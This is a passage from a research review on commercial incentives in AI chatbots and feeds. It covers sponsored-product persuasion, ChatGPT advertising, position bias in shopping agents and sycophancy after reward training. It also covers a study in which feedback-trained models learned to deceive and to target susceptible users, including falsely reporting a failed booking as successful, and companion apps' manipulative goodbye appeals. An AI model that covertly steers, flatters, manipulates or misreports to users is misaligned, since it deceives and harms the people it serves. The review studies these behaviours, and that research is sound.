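In one version, participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book was labelled. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. Given the standard errors, the effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The warning and labels may therefore have helped, but even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half of the participants choosing sponsored books. The two versions also ran about two weeks apart, in separate studies, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the others.

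The detection figures combine two questions. Researchers first asked people whether they had noticed any bias or steering, then asked those who said yes which books the chatbot had favoured. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% noticed something, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a detection rate of 17.9%. Most people failed because they noticed nothing. The 35.1% for the labelled version is harder to interpret, because a participant could have seen every label, still thought the chatbot's advice was fair, and been counted as detecting nothing.

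Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive. It personalised its descriptions less and described the unsponsored books more fully. The share of participants who bought sponsored books was still 13.9 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot, and the detection rate was about half that for open persuasion. A company worried about its reputation might well prefer that combination to the 61.2% from open persuasion.

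After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, but the evidence is weak. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and more than 60% of participants preferred the dollar, so most didn't much want the book, however they had chosen it. They were also comparing it with cash rather than with the book they would otherwise have picked. Offering to swap it for the best unsponsored match would have tested regret better.

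The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with the search page, though this last fall may be due to chance. If 35% had kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means about one in seven of them changed their mind. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have put people off more than the word "sponsored" did.

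Each participant made only one purchase, a cheap e-book, and a poor choice of e-book matters little to most people. People choosing a mortgage would presumably check more carefully, and people who use the same chatbot every week might learn to distrust it or come to rely on it. Real advertisers would also promote books to the readers most likely to enjoy them, which could make persuasion both more effective and less harmful. Most importantly, the 61.2% figure comes from models with explicit instructions to sell.

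Milder instructions can also steer recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants, and that most recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. The paper also tests defences that an ordinary user could type. The best one, which asks for a table in about thirty tokens, or roughly twenty words, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. This should work well for flights, where the important facts are prices and times, but would probably help less with novels.

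### Advertisements in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's advertisements are closer to the neutral versions of the e-book shop than to the persuasive ones. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, January 2026) set out five principles. Advertising would support the company's mission of benefiting humanity. Ads would not influence answers, and would be separate from them and labelled. Advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would not sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalisation and would always have a way to avoid ads, including a paid tier. OpenAI would "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and would put trust ahead of revenue.

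Ads launched in February for American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. They appear below the answer, with the advertiser's name, a headline, a short description and a picture. OpenAI said it would not show them to people it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI says free users can opt out of all ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

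OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes how the system chooses among ads:

1. An advertiser describes the conversations in which its product might be relevant. These hints guide the matching, but they don't work like the exact keywords of a search advertisement.
2. The system compares the ad's text and landing page with the current conversation. A custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.
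3. If the user allows personalisation, the system can also draw on her wider use of ChatGPT. Qiu and Mei give past chats and earlier responses to ads as examples.
4. The ads compete in a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, in which bids count for more when the ad fits and the winner pays roughly the least that would still have won.

Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and OpenAI suggests a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for conversions, such as purchases. In one common arrangement, they still pay by the click, but the system looks for people likely to buy. By August, most campaigns were billed by the click or aimed at an outcome, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

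EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* puts ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue at $100 million in March and $1 billion at the end of August. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures project revenue from a recent period over a full year, and Cyber Monday is an unusually good day to sell advertising, so the $3 billion rate may not last.

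Even $3 billion a year would be only about $3 for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, while Meta earns about $65 a year per person from advertising (18 cents a day).

### Incentives and the promises

Critics doubt that the principles will survive largely because of that gap. According to *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, an unsigned website, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned two days after the launch and wrote in The New York Times that the advertising put at risk the record of personal confidences people had built up in ChatGPT. The site also mentions a December 2025 report by The Information on internal mock-ups that suggested ChatGPT might favour sponsored content in its answers. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans.

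The general argument is that a company with a growing advertising business will keep finding reasons to loosen its rules. Advertising might affect a chatbot's answers even if the company follows those rules. If someone asks how to stop a door squeaking, a chatbot could helpfully suggest rubbing the hinge with a candle or compare three brands of lubricant. An ad would fit much better with the second answer. If OpenAI tested versions of ChatGPT and kept those that earned more, answers could gradually shift towards shopping without any advertiser influencing them. There is no evidence that this has happened.

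Even if OpenAI keeps its promise about time spent, it gains when people ask more questions or return more often, because each additional answer is a potential place for an ad. Training a model on users' approval could also lengthen conversations without anyone intending it.

OpenAI has a financial reason to keep its promises, though. It expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, mostly from subscriptions and businesses rather than advertising. Customers might leave if they suspected that companies were paying to influence the answers. The e-book experiment somewhat supports this, since people valued their choices less once they learned that a chatbot had steered them.

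Outsiders can check where a chatbot's ads appear. Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) audited chatbot ads and found that ChatGPT showed them below the response, separate from the generated text. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Ads for Agents* that they know of no other audit of advertising in a working chatbot.

Checking that ads don't influence answers is much harder. Researchers could put the same questions to free accounts with ads and free accounts that had opted out, and count how often each recommended an advertiser's brand. If the true rates were 12% and 10%, they would need about 3,800 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, but the test would show no difference if OpenAI had trained one model with advertising revenue in mind, because both groups would get the same altered answers. Detecting that influence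 would require a comparison with what the chatbot would have recommended without any commercial influence, which only the company could reconstruct.

The promise about time spent concerns internal targets that outsiders can't see. OpenAI says its measures of trust "have remained strong" as advertising has spread, but it gives no figures.

### Other companies' assistants

Google shows ads above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. It draws these ads from advertisers' existing campaigns. As of May 2026, Meta had not disclosed any paid placement in the answers of its assistant, Meta AI. But it said it might use people's conversations with the assistant to choose the ads and posts they see elsewhere in its apps. For example, a user who discusses hiking boots with Meta AI might see ads or posts about boots on Instagram.

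Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that their ads could appear in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and that Rufus might write text to accompany them. Having the assistant write such text comes closer to mixing advice with promotion than showing an ad below its answer does. Amazon also has a more direct interest in what shoppers buy, because it sells many of the products itself and takes a fee on most of the others.

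Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. It says that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence answers and that Claude will not include unrequested product placements. Users would notice a sponsored link, but the promise about influence is as hard to verify from outside as OpenAI's. Anthropic has less reason to break that promise while it sells no advertising.

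Qiu and Mei compared all of these companies except Amazon and found no publicly documented product that auctions places within the text of an answer. Academics have proposed such auctions, including one that would let advertisers bid on the choice of individual words.

### Agents that choose the product

An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can, for example, search shops, fill a basket and pay. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy certain products inside ChatGPT, and Microsoft and Perplexity have introduced similar features. The shopper usually still confirms the order, but the agent may already have narrowed several hundred products to one or two. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, although "AI-assisted" may mean only that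 they asked for advice.

Sellers will want to know what sways these agents. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told agents to choose a good product for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They then estimated a score *U* for each product, such that

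chance of choosing product j = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈)).

Anything that adds to a product's score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a badge reading "Overall Pick" added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by e^1.06 ≈ 2.9. For example, the badge would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 24%.

The scores can also be expressed in money. If an advantage adds *a* to the score, and *p* is the agent's sensitivity to price, a seller with that advantage can multiply its price by e^(a/p) and remain equally likely to make the sale:

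| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

For two of the three agents, a place in the top row was worth about as much as halving the price, even though position, unlike a good rating, is no reason to pay more. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and neither did giving them a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page. GPT-4.1 favoured the left column and Gemini the right, so a shop could not choose one slot that was best for every agent.

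Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini were all slightly less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag. The tag would lower a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. But advertisers also pay for position, and an ad that moved a product from the bottom row to the top would still have made Claude and GPT-4.1 much more likely to choose it, and Gemini slightly more likely.

Allouah and colleagues then had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised an iPhone case's share by 23.6 points. Only one seller's description was rewritten at a time. If every seller did this, many of the gains would presumably cancel out, and shoppers would have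 to read listings written for AI agents.

These agents date from mid-2025, and their successors probably make fewer obvious mistakes. Newer models were already better than older ones at picking the cheapest of several otherwise identical products. The researchers' instruction was also unusually vague. When they told agents to prioritise price, it influenced the agents' choices much more and badges mattered less, although position still had an effect. Shoppers can therefore partly protect themselves by saying what they care about. Updates can also change a model's biases. After one update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top.

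*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that in a simulated market, buying agents accepted the first offer they received from a business between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from offering a good price.

### Advertisements that only the agent sees

Agents often get information by calling outside tools, such as a hotel search, whose operators can put advertisements in the results. The user sees only what the agent passes on. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. Only 579, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising. This is a lower bound, because the researchers could not test servers that require a login.

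The ads that did appear were poorly labelled. Of the 6,499 ads the researchers collected, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Most of the ads they could trace came from the tools' own operators, typically as links that earn a commission on any sale. The tools might have recommended some of those products anyway.

The ads also changed with the user's intent. Asking a tool the same question twice produced ads that overlapped by 94% on average. Changing the question to show an interest in buying, or to make a narrower request, reduced the overlap by about 40 percentage points even though the subject stayed the same.

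If agents penalise a "Sponsored" tag, as they did in the imitation shop, operators have a reason to leave it off. Even when a label appears in the tool's results, it helps the user only if the agent repeats it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard field naming the advertiser and the link's destination, which the user's own software could display regardless of what the agent wrote.

### Donations and political opinions

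The e-book experiment involved small stakes, but other research suggests that AI can persuade people to give real money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, and that it also out-persuaded debating champions. Getting a donation is in some ways harder than selling a book because the donor gets nothing to keep, though many people also feel they ought to give to charity.

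Covert persuasion looks much weaker in politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

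Hiding the chatbot's intent also weakened persuasion in the e-book shop, but by much less than in the political experiment. The covert chatbot achieved about 40% of the open one's effect (13.9 points of 34.4), compared with about 5% in the political experiment. The most likely explanation is that the book buyers wanted a recommendation and had no settled view about what to choose, whereas the political arguments were incidental and ran against opinions people already held. The measures also differed, since the political experiment used a survey to detect changed opinions, while the e-book experiment only required readers to prefer a sponsored book at the moment of choosing.

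Most shopping conversations are more like the bookshop. A person who asks which coat to buy wants an answer, and an advertiser only needs her to prefer its coat until she has paid. The political result is more relevant to a different worry, that a chatbot could slowly change what people want through passing remarks. It is evidence against this for opinions people already hold, but tastes in coats may be easier to change.

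## Chatbots trained for approval and continued use

A chatbot without advertisements can still be shaped by the same incentives as a feed. Its developer wants to know which answers people like, and the easiest evidence to collect is whether users press the thumbs-up button, how long they keep talking and whether they come back. If the developer rewards the model for any of these, the model learns whatever wording raises that measure. This may be a clearer explanation, but it may also be praise, agreement or a reason to stay longer.

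### How approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT:

1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and train it to imitate good answers by people or other models.
2. They apply reinforcement learning, as Meta did with its ad-writing model AdLlama, so that responses with high scores become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
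3. If the new model passes the company's checks, a small number of users try it in an A/B test. Their ratings help decide whether everyone gets it.

The weights on the reward signals matter as much here as they do in a feed. Suppose a woman asks about her plan to spend her savings on a coffee van. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. The total reward is quality plus *w* times the chance of a thumbs-up. When *w* is 0.2, the frank answer scores higher, with 0.90 against 0.78. When *w* is 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, with 1.14 against 1.10, so the model is rewarded for flattering her even if nobody tells it to.

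### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to praise and agree with people. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

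The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, including some to the model's memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. The assessment was early and included neither a figure for how much flattery had increased nor a test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

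OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, and users' approval is a poor way to detect it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and went ahead with the launch.

OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good, and that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

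### How much current models flatter

Chatbots continued to flatter users after the rollback. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 messages, each from someone leaning one way on a decision such as how to invest some money. All 102, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no detectable trend in this bias since 2024.

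Other measures do show changes. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models on requests for praise. The Flash version's score rose from 2.77 in generation 2.0 to 3.66 in 2.5, then fell to 2.64 in 3.0. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reports a Stanford study that found models' tendency to agree with users has grown. These results may all be right, because a model can give more praise without becoming more one-sided in its arguments.

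The version of a model that the public uses can also differ from the one researchers usually test. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They submitted each one through both the developer interface and the consumer website:

| Model | Sycophantic responses, developer interface | Sycophantic responses, consumer website |
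|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures combine four behaviours, and some of them, such as softening criticism, may just be good manners. The most serious is telling both parties to the same quarrel that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface and 43.0% on its website, while ChatGPT did it more often on its website than through the developer interface. Companies may instruct their consumer products to be warm, which could explain the higher rates for three of the models, but the study couldn't test this.

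Flattery does not necessarily lead people to worse decisions. In another experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a decision, and some of them then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot favoured each person's side, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because even slanted advice contained facts and counterarguments they hadn't considered. This benefit almost disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic.

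Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI flattery?"), summarises experiments with 2,405 people by Cheng and colleagues. After one conversation about a personal quarrel, people who had talked to a flattering AI were surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise than people who had talked to an AI that the researchers had made unusually unflattering. On one exploratory measure, 50% of the first group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the second. These results don't show what an ordinary chatbot does compared with no chatbot at all.

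### Different answers for susceptible users

Some people give a thumbs-up to an answer that challenges them, and others only to one that agrees with them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such a mixture of users. Other language models played all the users and rated the answers, in settings such as asking for personal advice or booking a ticket.

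The researchers first made all the simulated users reward bad answers in certain situations. Although the models had already been through safety training, they learned to give harmful encouragement within a few rounds. In the booking task, some learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and rated the claim highly.

In the personal-advice setting, the researchers then made only a minority of users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful impulses and gave everyone else sensible advice. This maximises reward because each group gets the answers it rates highest. Training on paid raters' judgements carries less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

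Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test on 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The trained models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little. Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

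Williams and colleagues designed some simulated users to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are or whether any company's chatbot has learned to single them out. The models were also small by today's standards. A more capable model would presumably be better at recognising susceptible people, though its developer might also have better ways to check it.

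### Companion apps trained to keep people talking

Companion apps offer artificial friends, partners and fictional characters, so long conversations are much of the product. Chai, one of the companies that make these apps, described its attempts to train for long conversations in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Without changing the chatbot itself, the company had it write four possible replies to each message. A reward model scored the replies, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

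The researchers trained the reward model on records of earlier conversations, and tried three definitions of a good reply. By the first, a reply was good if the user kept talking. By the second, it was good if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. The third required both. They tested each version on new users for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
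|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. Choosing replies that people didn't reject hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as choosing replies that kept them talking. A company that wants users to return next month therefore has some reason to consider more than conversation length. But Chai's chatbot was weak by current standards and probably wrote many bad replies to filter out. Today's models write fewer, so a company may have less to gain from filtering and more reason to try other methods.

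### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

One such method is to make leaving awkward. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, August 2025) reports how companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly with each real app before announcing that it was leaving. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies contained an emotional appeal, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the chatbot would suffer. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, made no such appeals.

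In three sets of real chatbot conversations that the researchers examined, only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye. If those rates also held on the five apps, users would see an emotional appeal in roughly 4 to 9% of conversations. The audit can't show that anyone designed the appeals. A model that has learned to talk like characters in romantic fiction might produce them without any instruction to retain customers.

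To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. A separate group of 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it:

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
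| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| User is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |

People who saw the curiosity hook in the second row stayed an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. They did not expect to enjoy the extra conversation any more than the others did. The needier and more forceful replies made some people angry, and angry people also sent messages, though often just to tell the chatbot off. In a sample of conversations that continued after one of the five appeals, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

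People didn't hold the most effective tactic, the hook, against the app. A company that A/B tested these replies and tracked both use and complaints would probably keep the hook and drop the arm-grabbing. Like autoplay, the hook works just when a person would otherwise stop.

But the experiment probably exaggerates how well the tactic works. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and may not have needed to leave. In some of the extra messages, they just asked what the "one more thing" was. A user who gets the same message every night may learn to ignore it. The ratings in the last column are for an app that nobody had used.

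### Loneliness and attachment over several weeks

If chatbot companions make people less lonely, some extra use may be worth it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each session with a chatbot than before it. Loneliness also fell over the week among people who had no chatbot, perhaps because they found the researchers' daily questions comforting.

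Longer trials have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently. The trial was also too small to reveal a serious effect on one person in fifty.

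For a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model that differed in how much they acted like a friend, from cold and formal to warm and personal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and people had never found the warm versions more helpful.

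People with the warm versions showed more attachment, feeling sadder when conversations ended by an average of 6 points. This gap widened over the month even as the conversations became less appealing. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which distinguishes wanting something from liking it. A 6-point difference in sadness is far short of addiction, and much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. But the month of conversations brought no discernible improvement in psychological or social health to offset the added sadness.

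Because the appeal of a friendly chatbot fades, a company that trains on ratings of single conversations, as many do, will make its chatbot friendlier than people would choose after using it for a month.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because it was associated with less human contact. But participants chose to use the app, and people whose friendships are failing may well turn to a chatbot. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented dependency-like use in some groups but have not measured how often chatbots cause it in the general population.

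### From attachment to spending

The five apps with emotional farewells all sold premium features, and three also showed advertisements, so their owners can earn more if people stay longer or grow more attached. Some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite.

There is little evidence that these practices lead people to spend more. The farewell experiments measured messages, minutes and stated intentions, and Chai reported retention but not revenue. Neither can show whether someone who stays for another minute is more likely to subscribe, or whether an offer made at an emotional moment sells better than the same offer made at another time.

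An app could test whether the curiosity hook increases subscriptions by giving some users neutral farewells and others the hook, then comparing how many subscribe. If 5% of users would normally subscribe within a month and the hook raised this to 5.5%, the test would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a popular app could enrol that many in days.

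### Whether customers discourage flattery

Companies that sell subscriptions have a reason to avoid flattery, since people who pay for useful answers may leave if they get flattery instead. OpenAI, which says it does not optimise for time spent, withdrew its flattering update within days. The best evidence for this argument is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference may be chance. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points, so they responded more to a better model than to the amount of flattery.

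Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments made different comparisons, which could explain the conflicting results. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already took the user's side, while Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that pushed back. People may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern for warmth, with moderately friendly versions the most appealing. If people respond to flattery this way, competition for customers would stop companies from making their chatbots much more sycophantic, but a company that removed the flattery altogether would also lose customers.

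Customers can also discipline a company only for faults they notice. Someone who asks a chatbot who was to blame for an argument with her sister may never learn that it would have sided with her sister if her sister had asked. Faults are easier to notice when a customer pays for help with code, because she finds out fairly soon whether the program runs.

The argument is weakest for companion apps, whose customers mostly pay for companionship. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to the warm chatbots while enjoying them less. A subscriber who felt this way might keep renewing, and the developer would count her as satisfied.

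## Ranking feeds for something other than engagement

A company that doesn't want to treat every extra minute of use as a sign of satisfaction can rank its feed by something other than engagement. It can drop the weighted sum of predicted responses, add a term to it, reorder the posts afterwards or let users adjust the result. Most of these changes require the company to measure something new, and some reduce viewing time, at least at first.

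### Chronological feeds

The simplest change is to stop scoring posts and show the newest ones from the accounts a person follows. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the results of companies' tests of this change, following a workshop with staff from seven platforms. In a 2018 test of a partly chronological feed, time spent on Facebook fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept one group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

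In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, published in 2023, the chronological feed showed no effect on political attitudes, but it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal ranking demoted such sources, so removing it also removed some protection against them.

The later experiment on X also found that the algorithmic feed increases engagement, but the effect of switching it off may vary. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulated chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the months. Users also spread their attention more evenly among the accounts they already retweeted.

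The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that a company can keep personalising a feed while changing what it ranks for, so today's default feeds and chronological ones are not the only options.

### Asking people whether they were satisfied

YouTube explained in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts their viewing as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have answered, and checks it against ratings held out of the training. It then ranks videos using the predicted ratings along with predicted clicks and watch time.

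Few people answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou shows a small box with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of people who see it respond, which gives at most one answer for every 10,000 views. If engineers added these answers directly to the training data, the viewing records would outweigh them. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own small part of the model and trained the main ranking to move towards that part's predictions.

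In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a per cent in both. But the question appears while the video is still playing, once the viewer has seen seven seconds or half of it. Someone might be satisfied with each of forty videos and still regret the hour spent watching them. Asking the next morning would measure regret better, though even fewer people might answer.

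The people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Suppose a company shows a survey to 1,000 keen users and 1,000 casual ones. Of the keen users, 4% answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the casual users, 1% answer, and 40% of those are satisfied. The company gets 50 answers, of which 36, or 72%, are positive, although the average of the two groups is 60%. *USM* (2024) describes a remedy called inverse propensity weighting, which multiplies each answer by one divided by the probability of getting it. Each keen user's answer then counts 25 times and each casual user's 100 times, which brings the estimate to 60%. This works only if the casual users who answer resemble the casual users who don't.

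The wording of survey questions also matters. Several workshop participants reported that people rarely choose anything but four or five on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". One platform said its predicted survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real ones, but even such weak predictions can be useful across millions of posts. When Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Ranking by what people say they want can also have side effects. For example, the simulated Twitter feed mostly removed posts from the other political side.

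### Predicting who will come back

Pinterest looked for behaviour that predicts return visits, while Meta surveyed viewers in 18 countries about how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Retentive Relevance* (2026) that adding the answers to a model that already used a good deal of information about each person raised its accuracy in predicting next-day returns from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether the video was worth viewers' time or matched their interests did not detectably improve the predictions.

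The engineers then trained a second model to predict this answer for any person and video. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, the video gets a fixed bonus in the final ranking. Below 38%, it gets a penalty that grows with the distance from 38%, so a video at 18% loses twice as much as one at 28%. Videos in between keep their original score.

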